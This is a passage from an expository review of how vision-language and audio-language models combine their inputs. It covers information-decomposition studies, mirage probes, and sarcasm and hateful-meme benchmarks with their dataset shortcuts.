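$$S = I_{\text{real}} - I_{\text{smallest}}.$$

Here $I_{\text{real}}$ is the information about the answer that the two inputs carry together in the real data, and $I_{\text{smallest}}$ is the least they could carry in any arrangement of this kind.

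In the weather puzzle, the real total is one bit. Each caption is sarcastic half the time, and so is each picture. A coin flip that ignored both would produce the same figures, and the inputs would carry no information about the answer. The smallest total is therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy. In the rain test, either input alone determines the answer, so the whole bit is redundancy, even though the Shapley values were the same in both cases.

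But synergy doesn't always require a model that can handle interactions. If the puzzle is changed so that only "Lovely weather" with the stormy picture is sarcastic, it follows the pattern logicians call "and", for which Liang and colleagues report 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.31 bits of redundancy. The redundancy arises because either "awful" or the sunny picture is enough to rule out sarcasm. An additive model can still get all four items right by giving "lovely" and the stormy picture one point each and calling only a total of two sarcastic, so EMAP would find no loss of accuracy. Synergy in the data therefore shows that both inputs matter jointly, while EMAP tests whether a model's accuracy depends on more than adding their contributions.

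Computing these quantities for real pictures and sentences is hard. Liang and colleagues' exact method works when each input has up to about 100 possible values, so continuous data must first be grouped into bins. For richer data, they train neural networks on small batches of items to search for the distribution that solves the problem. Both methods recovered the correct figures for simple patterns like those above, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy on photographs.

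### Two studies of large models that seem to disagree

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the approximate method to 26 open models on four multiple-choice tests. They ran each item with both inputs, then with the image replaced by noise, then with the text replaced by noise, and recorded the probability of each option. They decomposed the information about the model's own answers, so they did not use the correct answers.

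Redundancy and information unique to the image were small everywhere. Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on MMBench, a general test, and POPE, a test of whether models can tell if objects are present. The rank correlation between synergy and accuracy was about 0.75 on both (1 would mean identical rankings). It was only 0.36 and 0.43 on two other tests, one of them medical, where models relied more on knowledge from text. InternVL and Qwen models tended to have more synergy, while Gemma-3 and Cambrian models tended to have more information unique to language.

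Xiu and colleagues also removed the images and found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy. The correlations were 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two tests. These results support the measure, but some of the correlation may reflect differences in ability, because a model that does very poorly on a test with images has little accuracy to lose without them.

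The other study, *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined LLaVA-1.5-7B on six kinds of GQA question. In the last layer, 82% of the information about the answer was unique to language and about 6% was unique to vision. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the paper's figures for the six tasks average between 5% and 6%. By either figure, the model seems to combine its inputs very little.

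The two studies use the word "language" differently. Xiu and colleagues compared the picture and question as they entered the language model. Wu, Zhang and Zhou compared the model's internal states at the picture's positions with those at the question's positions, layer by layer. By the last layer, the question's positions may contain a lot of information from the picture, and the analysis counts all of it as language. Information unique to vision was highest in the first layers and then fell, which fits this explanation. A high share for language in a late layer is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the picture.

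The second study's amounts also can't be literal, because they total about 14 to 32 bits. Hessel and Lee counted about 1,800 possible answers in GQA, and choosing among that many takes at most 11 bits. Wu, Zhang and Zhou describe their method as a proxy for the structure of the information, not an exact measurement.

### Six ways to spread facts across inputs

Researchers can build a chosen kind of information into a test instead of estimating what kind it contains. For *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote simple logic problems in which a fact such as "Bob is curious" and a rule such as "Curious people are purple" imply that Bob is purple. The rules were always text, while a fact could be a sentence, a synthetic voice or a small diagram. They gave 1,000 problems of each kind to four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each problem had four options, so guessing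 would score 25%.

The paper uses six patterns. The table compares average accuracy on five of them with accuracy on versions that put the decisive facts in only one kind of input. The single-input figures in the first three rows come from the differences the paper reports.

| Pattern | How the facts are placed | All inputs | Text only | Diagram only | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same fact in every input | 90.7% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
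| Alternative | A different fact in each, any one sufficient | 98.7% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| Entailment | One step of a chain in each | 77.9–83.2% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Independence | The useful fact in one, distractors in the others | 70.3% | 94.5% | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Complementary | Three facts, all needed, one in each | 52.0% | 94.6% | 73.2% | 82.4% |

In the sixth pattern, contradiction, each input supports a different answer, so no single answer is right. Baichuan-Omni most often gave the answer supported by the diagram, Qwen2.5-Omni the one supported by the voice, and MiniCPM-o and Phi-4 the one supported by the text. All four models reasoned best from text, so the input a model favored wasn't always the one it reasoned from best.

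Extra inputs helped most clearly in the alternative pattern, where the model doesn't need to combine them. A model that misinterpreted the voice could still use the sentence or the diagram. Repeating the same fact across inputs gave better results than a diagram or voice alone, but on average worse results than text alone.

The complementary pattern most resembles the weather puzzle, and it produced the worst results. Average accuracy was 21 points lower with the facts spread across the inputs than with all of them in a diagram, the weakest single input. If the models' only problem had been reading some inputs badly, the mixed score should have fallen between the best and worst single-input scores. Baichuan-Omni scored 30.2%, barely above guessing. But Phi-4 scored 79.1%, compared with 80.0% from diagrams alone, so not all models of this size fail this way.

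The entailment result is harder to interpret. In those problems, the last fact in the chain is enough to answer the question, and the single-input versions contain only that fact. The lower score might mean that models can't follow a chain across inputs, as the researchers suggest, or that the extra facts distracted them.

Wang, Hou and colleagues propose two causes. One is that models struggle to recognise facts and reason about them in a single pass. Three of the models recognised the facts almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, and they reasoned well from text. Asking them to list the facts first and then solve the problem raised accuracy substantially. This remedy is easy to apply, but it turns every fact into text before the reasoning starts, so it may work by avoiding the need to combine different inputs.

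The other proposed cause is that models merge the inputs in a biased way in their early layers. The researchers could tell from the pattern of attention whether a fact came from text, voice or diagram, and in Qwen2.5-Omni most of that signal was in the first four layers. When they made attention in those layers more even, accuracy on the independence pattern rose. The same change in middle or late layers had little effect. This is better evidence than the attention pattern alone, because they altered the model and measured its answers. It shows that early attention matters, but not that bias between inputs was the precise fault, because the change affected everything in those layers.

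### What researchers can decode from a mirage

A model that describes a missing picture is inventing the description, but a model that has the picture might also ignore it and answer as it would without it. *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers.

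The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in four ways without changing its meaning. They ran every version with and without the image and labelled the response given with the image. A response counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image. It counted as genuine if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. They excluded all other responses as ambiguous. When one wording of a question produced a mirage-like response and another produced a genuine one, they paired the two, which had the same image and nearly the same text.

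A linear probe on the main stream of activations between layers classified 65–75% of responses correctly for Ovis2.5-2B and 57–72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would get 50%. Probes also worked on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers, but not on the image encoder or the connector. More complex probes were not much better.

The words of a response might reveal its label, so the researchers also trained a classifier on the text alone. On the paired data, it scored 45–67%, below the linear probe in every comparison but once by only about one point. Without pairing, it scored 68–82% and usually beat the linear probe. Pairing was therefore essential for detecting a signal beyond the words, and even with pairing, the evidence for one is weak on some tests.

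Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 71–97% on the paired data in the main stream. The paper recommends this probe for detecting mirages. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the label depends on whether the two responses match and the activations came from conversations that included those responses. If one response names a diagnosis and the other is a refusal, the activations will differ because the words differ. A fair text baseline would also have to compare both responses.

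The paper proposes two kinds of mirage. In a "textual bias" mirage, the question alone suggests an answer and the model gives it. In a "spurious image" mirage, the question isn't enough to suggest an answer, so the model forms an internal substitute for the image and answers from that. If this is right, better-written questions would prevent only the first kind.

The main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the radiology test. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD items with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how Ovis's probability for the right answer changed when the actual question replaced "What is the answer?". On average, the probability rose on the other two tests but fell on VQA-RAD. They infer that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images, while the other tests produce a mix of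 spurious and non-spurious ones that makes the probe less accurate.

A more direct check didn't support this. If the two kinds were confusing the probe, training it only on questions that need the image should have helped. But those probes were right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than probes trained on the other questions. The researchers respond that people and models may need images for different things. That is possible, but VQA-RAD may also just be an easier dataset for a probe. The researchers present the two kinds as a finding in the abstract but, more reasonably, as a hypothesis in the limitations section.

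### Drift towards the text in late layers

Wang and colleagues, who built MR-Bench, looked inside the small model they had trained to judge sentiment from text, sound and video. They ran it on each clip with everything, with one input at a time, and with placeholders in place of all content. The instructions dominate the model's internal state in every run, so they subtracted the state from the placeholder run and compared what was left:

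$$\rho_j = \cos\big(h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{empty}},\; h_j - h_{\text{empty}}\big).$$

A value of 1 means the state with all inputs points in the same direction as the state with input $j$ alone, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

Average alignment with the text was between 0.49 and 0.63 in the first two thirds of the layers, depending on the dataset, and between 0.68 and 0.81 in the last third, while alignment with the video fell. When the researchers removed the text, alignment shifted towards the sound instead. In the last third of the layers on one dataset, it was 0.93 with the sound and 0.38 with the video.

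This is consistent with the model's tendency to follow the words, but doesn't explain that tendency. Late layers prepare the answer, so if the full input and the text alone both lead the model to "negative", the two states will probably become similar in those layers, whichever input led to the answer in the full run. Wang and colleagues state that their measure does not capture causal contribution.

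In their own results, the distance between the full state and the text state hardly separated individual clips with conflicting inputs from those whose inputs agreed (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 on three datasets). Checking whether the model's answers from single inputs disagreed worked much better (AUROC of up to 0.92), and it is easier because it requires no access to the model's internals.

### Blocking and replacing internal signals

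Probes have the same limitation as alignment. A probe may find that a model's activations encode the weather in a picture even if no later step uses that information. Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects the answer.

Researchers can block the flow of information inside the model, for example by preventing the question's positions from attending to the picture. The model still receives the ordinary picture and question, so this tests one route through the model instead of the whole input. Researchers can also replace part of the model's internal state. In the weather puzzle, they could run "Lovely weather" once with the sunny picture and once with the stormy one, then copy part of the internal state from the stormy run into the sunny run. If the answer changes from sincere to sarcastic, that part carried the picture's influence. If copying only the states at the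 caption's positions is enough to change the answer, the picture's information had already reached the caption.

Replacement has an advantage over blocking because it copies a state from a real run. Blocking a route can put the model into a state that never occurred in training, which raises the same doubt as a grey canvas.

To test their idea that models translate pictures into language, Wu, Zhang and Zhou blocked all attention from the question's positions to the picture's positions in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that more information would remain unique to vision, that synergy would rise, and that the total would rise as the model compensated.

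All three happened in two of the six tasks, one about relations between objects and one about logical choices, where the total rose by 8.6% and 4.1% respectively. In a task that asked for an object's attribute, the total rose by 10% and synergy by 25%, but information unique to vision stayed at about zero. In a task that compared attributes, information unique to vision fell. The two tasks with the most redundancy hardly changed, with totals down 2.1% and 0.9%. The researchers attribute this to the other routes that redundant information can take.

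The experiment shows that this route affects the model's internal states, more in some tasks than in others. It only weakly supports the full theory, because most tasks didn't follow all three predictions, and those predictions concern information estimates that are too large to take literally, rather than the model's answers. A more convincing test would block the same route on matched pairs and count correct answers. If paired accuracy fell sharply while accuracy on text-only questions held steady, and blocking an equal number of other connections did little harm, then the model very likely needs the route to combine the picture with the question.

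## Sarcasm in image and caption: what the picture adds

Tweets are convenient data for sarcasm research because many users mark their own sarcasm with a hashtag. In MMSD, a 2019 collection of 24,635 English tweets with images, tweets with a hashtag such as #sarcasm were labeled sarcastic and the rest sincere.

### How hashtags and emoji gave the answer away

*MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that sarcastic tweets in the MMSD dataset had more than one hashtag on average, and sincere ones fewer than one. Of the emoji in the dataset, 80.7% appeared in only one of the two classes. A model could therefore do well by counting hashtags and memorising emoji. RoBERTa, a text-only language model from 2019, classified 94.0% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 87.4% for the best earlier system that also received the images.

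To repair the dataset, Qin and colleagues deleted all hashtags and emoji from the texts. They also hired people to recheck every tweet labelled sincere, because an author can be sarcastic without saying so in a hashtag. The recheck covered more than half of the samples, which the paper describes as changed, but the label counts imply that only about 1,090 tweets (4% of the dataset) moved from sincere to sarcastic.

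| Model | Input | Accuracy on MMSD | Accuracy on MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sincere" | None | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 94.0% | 79.7% |
| ViT | Image | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| HKE | Both | 87.4% | 76.5% |
| Att-BERT | Both | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| Multi-view CLIP | Both | 88.3% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa's F1 fell from 92.5 to 76.2, so much of its earlier score had clearly come from the hashtags and emoji. HKE, the best earlier multimodal system on the old data, fell below RoBERTa on the new data, which suggests that it had relied on the same cues.

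Qin and colleagues' own model, Multi-view CLIP, beats RoBERTa by 6 points on the repaired data. It makes one prediction from the text, one from the image and one from both, and adds them up. When the researchers dropped the training objective for the joint prediction, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, to 82.4%. So perhaps half of the lead comes from the part of the model that can combine the inputs, and even that part could have learned from each input separately. EMAP, which removes the interactions between inputs from a model's scores, would test more directly whether the model combines them.

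Nobody rechecked the tweets labelled sarcastic during the repair, so about nine in ten sarcastic labels in MMSD2.0 still come from an author's hashtag, which the reader can no longer see. Some of these tweets may be impossible to recognise as sarcastic without the hashtag.

### MMSD3.0 and the words inside pictures

For *MMSD3.0*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,833 tweets and Amazon reviews, each with two to four images, and had two people label each post instead of using hashtags as labels. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 79.7 from the text alone. Four earlier systems given both text and images scored between 75.1 and 82.0, and the paper's own system, CIRM, scored 84.4. Two models given only the images classified 60% and 64% of posts correctly, compared with 61% for always answering "not sarcastic".

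The small gap is probably not mainly due to the older systems' design, although Zhao and colleagues attribute it to that. These systems expect one image, so they had to take several images tiled into one. But when the researchers adapted the same four systems to encode each image separately, the scores ranged from 77.8 to 81.5, still about what RoBERTa gets without any images.

CIRM does better, but much of what it gets from the pictures is more text. Over 65% of the images contain readable words, which a separate text-recognition program extracts for CIRM. Without them, its F1 fell to 81.6, only 2 points above RoBERTa. CIRM can also take a review's star rating as input, and one star beside "Works perfectly!" strongly suggests sarcasm. The objects, faces and scenes in the pictures may therefore add very little on this dataset, at least for the systems tested so far.

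MMSD3.0 may also contain a new shortcut. To reflect the spread of machine-written posts, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B write sarcastic texts for 1,444 sets of images and GPT-4o choose the best candidates. If all of these stayed in the final dataset, they make up about a third of its sarcastic posts. None of the sincere posts are machine-written, so a model could label the machine-written ones correctly by recognising their style, without understanding the joke. The trained multimodal systems classified 89–98% of the machine-written posts correctly, compared with 76–83% of the real ones.

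These posts may be more obvious, since the selection prompt asked for sharp, clear sarcasm. GPT-4o, which had no training on the dataset, also did better on them than on the real posts (83% against 71%). Qwen did too (96% against 69%), but it had written these posts itself.

### Three captions for one picture

In all three datasets, a model can answer correctly by noticing that text and picture disagree. PragMatch, the August 2026 test from Mukhametsharip and colleagues, was designed to catch models that treat any disagreement as sarcasm. It has 1,000 images with three captions each. A photograph of a packed commuter train might have these:

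- **Sarcastic:** "So glad I paid for a seat."
- **Literal:** "People stand close together in a train."
- **Mismatched:** "A woman waits on an empty platform."

A model that calls a caption sarcastic whenever it conflicts with the picture would get a perfect score on a test with only sarcastic and literal captions. It fails on the mismatched caption, which conflicts with the picture but isn't sarcastic. The most important score is therefore paired accuracy on the sarcastic and mismatched captions for the same image.

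The sarcastic captions are tweets from MMSD2.0. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, wrote the literal captions and was instructed to describe only what is visible. For each mismatched caption, the researchers found the five images most similar to the picture, removed any that were too closely or too distantly related to it, and took a caption from one of the rest. The mismatched captions also seem to be machine-written descriptions.

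### What four open models did

The models had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the caption was sarcastic with respect to the image. Ordinary accuracy here is measured on the sarcastic and mismatched captions.

| Model | Sarcastic captions right | Mismatched captions right | Literal captions right | Ordinary accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 52.9% | 7.4% |
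| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 56.6% | 13.4% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4% | 96.7% | 39.2% | 53.5% | 10.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 43.1% | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| People | 71.5% | 100% | 93.5% | 85.8% | 71.5% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Three of the four models have a paired accuracy well below the 25% that coin flips would give, because they answer "no" to almost every sarcastic or mismatched caption. If Qwen had given its few "yes" answers at random, its paired accuracy would have been about 7%, about half its actual 13.4%. The same calculation gives 5% for InternVL, 6% for Idefics and 24% for LLaVA, and all three scored higher.

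Two human annotators judged 400 items and recognised every mismatched caption, but missed 28.5% of the sarcastic ones. The deleted hashtags are a likely reason, because the label often reflects what the author meant rather than what a reader can tell without them.

With this prompt, all four models made more false positives on literal captions than on mismatched ones. LLaVA called 57% of the literal captions sarcastic and only 14% of the mismatched ones. Mukhametsharip and colleagues cite LLaVA's poor score on literal captions as a sign that it treats any inconsistency between image and caption as sarcasm, but literal captions are consistent with their pictures, so the score is evidence against that interpretation.

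These errors suggest that the models used the picture. If the literal and mismatched captions are the same kind of text, they differ mainly in whether they fit the image, and LLaVA's answers differed a lot between the two. LLaVA seems to have used the picture to check whether the caption fit, and then given the wrong answer about sarcasm.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Behind each answer is a graded score, which the researchers computed from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers:

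$$s = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

The model in effect answers "yes" when $s$ is above zero. Qwen had an AUROC of 90.0% on sarcastic and mismatched captions but a paired accuracy of 13.4%, because almost all its scores for both kinds were below zero. If the two sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped and equally spread, the best threshold would raise accuracy from 56.6% to about 82%.

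The results on literal captions make it hard to believe that Qwen can recognise sarcasm but has too high a threshold for answering "yes". Its AUROC on sarcastic and literal captions was only 62.3%, and it answered "yes" to slightly more of the literal captions (15.2%) than of the sarcastic ones (13.9%). A lower threshold would catch more sarcasm, but it would also flag many plain descriptions.

Idefics is an extreme case of the problem. Its AUROC was 82.5% against mismatched captions and 14.2% against literal ones, so it usually scored literal captions highest, sarcastic ones next and mismatched ones lowest. This order would be expected if "yes" partly meant "this caption fits the picture". A high AUROC against mismatched captions is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises sarcasm, unless the model also ranks sarcastic captions above literal ones.

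### How much the prompt changes

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also tested a step-by-step prompt, which asked the model to describe the image, the text, their joint meaning and the author's intended message before answering. With this prompt, all four models said "yes" to sarcastic captions much more often. Qwen recognised 70.8% of them, but it also called 38.5% of the mismatched captions sarcastic, up from 0.7%. Its paired accuracy rose to 38.3%, but its AUROC fell from 90.0% to 73.0%, which a change in threshold alone would not cause.

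LLaVA's paired accuracy fell from 50.6% to 28.1%. It recognised 96.7% of the sarcastic captions but also called 70% of the mismatched ones sarcastic. InternVL now showed the behaviour that PragMatch was built to detect, calling 60% of the mismatched captions sarcastic but only 17% of the literal ones.

In *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how prompts affect 12 open models on the 2,409 test tweets of MMSD2.0. One prompt asked whether the tweet was sarcastic. Another asked the model to score how well the tweet could be read as sarcastic, and a third how well it could be read as sincere. The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt, took the majority answer, and converted the scores to verdicts using a cutoff of 0.5.

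LLaVA-1.5-13B called 16% of the tweets sarcastic when a neutral prompt asked for a verdict, all of them when asked for a sarcastic reading, and 0.2% when asked for a sincere one. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B gave 38%, 63% and 12%. In the dataset, 43% of the tweets are labeled sarcastic. Part of this variation comes from the models following the prompt's instruction to look for a particular reading. But some verdicts were extreme even with the neutral prompt. InternVL2-8B called every tweet sarcastic in all three versions, although its successor of the same size answered "no" to nearly every PragMatch caption. An experimenter could easily mistake either tendency for a finding about sarcasm.

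The larger models were steadier when only the wording changed, and also more accurate. With the plain prompt, Qwen2-VL-72B got 78.5% right and InternVL2-76B got 76.9%. Both scores are close to the 79.7% that RoBERTa got from text alone after training on the dataset.

Examples in the prompt help only some models. In *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, Basnet, Farabi and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3's score on MMSD2.0 rose from 60% to 73% after one worked example. Six other open models scored between 46% and 64% however many examples they received.

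An F1 score can hide a model's habit of always answering "yes". *Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?* (Wang, Zhang and Jing, 2025) reports an F1 of 57.4 for LLaVA on the original MMSD, which looks mediocre but not hopeless. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would score 56.9. The problem is much easier to see in accuracy, where LLaVA scored 41.1% and labelling every tweet sarcastic would score 39.8%.

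### Adding "lol" and fake image text

To find out which surface cues the models followed, Mukhametsharip and colleagues added text to captions that were not sarcastic. Some additions were markers such as "lol" or "ironic", and others were stylistic, such as hashtags and exclamation marks. A third kind quoted text supposedly visible in the picture, such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'", while the picture itself stayed the same.

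With the direct prompt, LLaVA got 85.9% of the unaltered mismatched captions right. The share it got right both before and after alteration was 40.4% for words like "lol", 50.7% for stylistic changes and 9.4% for the fake image text. For Qwen, these shares were 78.9%, 88.3% and 76.1%, down from 99.3% on the unaltered captions. InternVL and Idefics hardly changed, but they answered "no" to almost everything, so their stability isn't evidence of understanding.

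The researchers assume that none of these additions changes the right answer. That is doubtful for additions like "lol" and "yeah, right", which people use to signal that they are joking, and the paper reports no human judgements of the altered captions. The fake image text is the better test, because a model can check the picture for the words and find that they aren't there. In the paper's example, three models instead treated the phrase as a sign of scepticism or irony.

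Sometimes the added word seems to change an answer that was already borderline. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen described a "humorous contrast" between a businessman and the beach he was relaxing on, but answered "no". After the researchers added "lol", it answered "yes".

Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because some of the published figures cannot be right. By the paper's definition, the share of answers correct both before and after a change cannot exceed the share correct before it. Yet for Qwen with the step-by-step prompt, the paper reports an average of 77.6% correct both before and after, but only 61.5% correct before. LLaVA's collapse is too large for an error of this size to explain.

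### Why three models did better without the picture

When Mukhametsharip and colleagues removed the images, paired accuracy rose for three of the four models. But their comparison seems to mix two prompts. The scores with images match the direct-prompt results for InternVL, LLaVA and Idefics, while Qwen's 38.3% matches its step-by-step result; its direct-prompt score was 13.4%. The researchers do not say which prompt they used without the images, so it helps to compare those scores with the results from both prompts.

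| Model | With picture, direct prompt | With picture, step-by-step prompt | Without picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4% | 25.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4% | 38.3% | 55.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6% | 28.1% | 71.6% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% |

Under either prompt, InternVL, Qwen and LLaVA did better without the picture than with it, and Idefics did worse. The size of the effect is much less certain, since Qwen's gain is 17 points by one comparison and 42 by the other.

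The way the captions were collected offers a simpler explanation than the picture confusing these models. Some captions are tweets and others are machine-written descriptions, and the source usually reveals the label. A model that can tell the two apart can answer most of the test, and without a picture it has no other cue. Audience laughter can reveal the label in the same way in clips from television comedies.

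The caption-only classifier got 99.6% of the items right, which confirms that this cue is enough. The researchers trained it on top of BERT, an older text model, without changing BERT's own parameters, and kept all captions for the same image together in either the training or the test data. Its paired accuracy was 99.3%, compared with 71.5% for people. Since it beat people by 28 points without seeing the images, it has almost certainly learned something other than sarcasm. A second classifier, which received only formatting features, had a paired accuracy of 5.3%, so the cue must be mainly in the wording.

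Removing the picture may also have changed how often the models answered "yes". Two of the three that improved had answered "no" to nearly every sarcastic caption when they had the picture, so answering "yes" more often would have raised their scores even if they were no better at telling sarcastic captions from others. Comparing the AUROC with and without the picture would separate this effect from a real gain in recognition, but the paper reports the AUROC only for runs with the picture. Another complication is that the direct prompt asks whether the caption is sarcastic "with respect to the image", which makes little sense when there is no image.

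The ablation shows that PragMatch cannot establish that a model combines caption and picture. A better version would use real tweets for all the captions and pair each one with two pictures, one that makes it sarcastic and one that makes it sincere. The caption's style would then not help a model tell the sarcastic pairing from the sincere one.

### Jokes that work without the picture

In *PunchBench*, Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove caption cues by rewriting the captions. Their test has 6,000 image-caption pairs from cartoons, posts, comments and memes, and half of the pairs contain a joke or sarcastic remark. They used GPT-3.5 to write two more versions of each caption, one with synonyms, which should keep the joke, and one with opposites, which should remove it.

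Some captions contradict themselves. The researchers give the example "I am so glad today! What a disgusting rainy day!", which a reader can suspect is sarcastic without seeing the photograph. They split such captions into their two conflicting parts before rewriting them.

Later work, including the PragMatch paper, cites PunchBench (Ouyang and colleagues) for the finding that models often answer from the caption alone. PunchBench gives an example: without seeing the image, the open model CogVLM2 correctly judged a self-contradictory caption about flying. It doesn't report how often this happens. The stronger evidence is that CogVLM2's accuracy dropped noticeably when the researchers rewrote the captions, which suggests it had relied on particular words in the originals. Clumsy rewriting could cause a similar drop, but people answered 98.3% of a sample of yes-or-no questions correctly, so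 most of the captions must still have made sense.

GPT-4o was the best of the models tested, scoring 77.5% when asked whether a pair contains a joke. It scored 64.2% on choosing which of two captions made the joke and 50.8% on picking the right description of the pair from four options. People scored 97.7% and 90.7% on the last two tasks. The two-caption result is surprisingly low, since GPT-4o had written the wrong caption itself as a plain description of the image, much like the literal captions in PragMatch. A trained classifier would probably learn to use that difference in minutes, but it doesn't necessarily help a model that has never trained on the test.

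GPT-4o's yes-or-no score rose to 80.7% when it was asked the easier questions first. These results are all from GPT-4o and models of its generation, so they are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would do.

### Hateful memes: a skunk or a bunch of roses

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) used altered pictures and captions well before PragMatch. It illustrates the approach with a meme that reads "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Neither the text nor the picture is mean by itself. The meme becomes harmless if the skunk is replaced with roses, or if the text is changed to "skunks have a very particular smell".

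Wherever they could, annotators made such changes to hateful memes, which attack people for characteristics such as religion or disability. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. On the test set, a text-only model got 62.8% right, two image-only models got about 52% each, the best model given both text and image got 69.5%, and people got 84.7%.

The researchers also tested a model that averages the scores of a text-only and an image-only model. This additive model scored 63.2%, barely more than the text-only model. The best model's 6-point lead is therefore a reasonable hint that it combined the inputs, though it may just have processed each one better.

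Kiela and colleagues write that a system has to be multimodal to solve the task. That is true of a perfect score, but a text-only model could still do very well. Suppose it learned to recognise every text that appears in a hateful meme and called all of them hateful:

| Kind of meme | Share of test set | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% | Right |
| Hateful through one input, nearly always the text | 10% | Right |
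| Hateful text moved to a harmless picture | 20% | Wrong |
| Picture from a hateful meme with a harmless new text | 20% | Right |
| Other harmless memes | 10% | Right |

It would score 80%, more than any model in the paper. The altered memes make guessing from text harder but don't rule it out, because the test scores each meme separately and doesn't pair every text equally often with a picture that makes it hateful and one that makes it harmless.

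*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most of the hateful memes were made harmless by replacing their text with a mere description of the picture. A model can therefore learn to guess that a meme is harmless when its text describes the picture, which is nearly the same shortcut as in PragMatch.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that more recent multimodal models still consistently beat single-input ones on this dataset and two others, and concluded that visual information is critical. The result supports the weaker claim that the pictures help, because an additive model, which sums separate scores for image and text, can also outscore both of its parts. One of the other two datasets, on US politics, originally had many of the same memes in its training and test sets, which inflated some earlier results.

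For frontier models, the closest evidence comes from HarMeme, another collection of harmful memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) reports results for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on HarMeme's 354 test images. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 78.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.78, while Kimi K2.6 ranked the memes only slightly better than chance. Harmful memes are evidently difficult even for strong general models, but these scores don't show whether the models' answers would change if someone replaced the skunk with roses.

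## Spoken sarcasm: comparing transcript, sound and video

Someone who hears a sarcastic remark in person gets the words, the tone of voice and the speaker's face at once. A researcher can separate these into a transcript, a soundtrack and a muted video, then test a model on seven combinations: each input alone, each pair, and all three. Comparing the results shows what each input adds with and without the others.

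### Seven combinations on one model

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare inputs on two datasets in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Understanding*. In their 2026 revision, they ran Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on all seven combinations of transcript, sound and video without training it for the task.

MUStARD++ has 1,202 English clips, mostly from sitcoms such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 181 in the test set. MCSD has 2,705 clips of Chinese stand-up comedy, with 406 in the test set. To build MCSD, Gao, Wang and colleagues had annotators find sarcastic passages and pair each with a sincere one nearby (*A Multimodal Chinese Dataset for Cross-lingual Sarcasm Detection*). Each of the 139 comedians contributes about as many sincere clips as sarcastic ones, so recognising the speaker does little to help detect sarcasm.

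On MUStARD++, the model did best with all three inputs, with an F1 of 62.2 compared with 53.9 from the transcript alone. On MCSD, it scored higher with the transcript alone (58.4) than with all three inputs (56.3). None of these scores is high. *SarcasmMiner* (2026) reports 59.8% accuracy for the same model on MUStARD++, where guessing would get about half right. The larger Qwen3-Omni-30B reached 67.0%, and the smaller model reached 70.2% after training on the task.

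### Corrected and spoiled answers

A change in F1 is a net figure too, so it helps to count the answers that changed in each direction. A corrected answer was wrong before the input was added and right afterwards, and a spoiled answer went the other way. The change in accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{corrected} - \text{spoiled}}{N}.$$

When Li and colleagues added sound to the transcript on MUStARD++, 24 wrong answers became right and 13 right answers became wrong, a net gain of 11 out of 181, or 6.1 percentage points.

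On MCSD, adding sound reduced missed cases of sarcasm by 34 but created 43 false positives. The percentages and F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts, and the last column shows the results of labeling every clip sarcastic.

| | Transcript | Transcript and sound | Always "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic clips found (of 187) | 115 | 149 | 187 |
| Sincere clips wrongly flagged (of 219) | 97 | 140 | 219 |
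| Accuracy | 58.4% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| F1 for sarcastic clips | 57.6 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| F1 for sincere clips | 59.1 | 47.0 | 0 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 58.4 | 54.8 | 31.5 |

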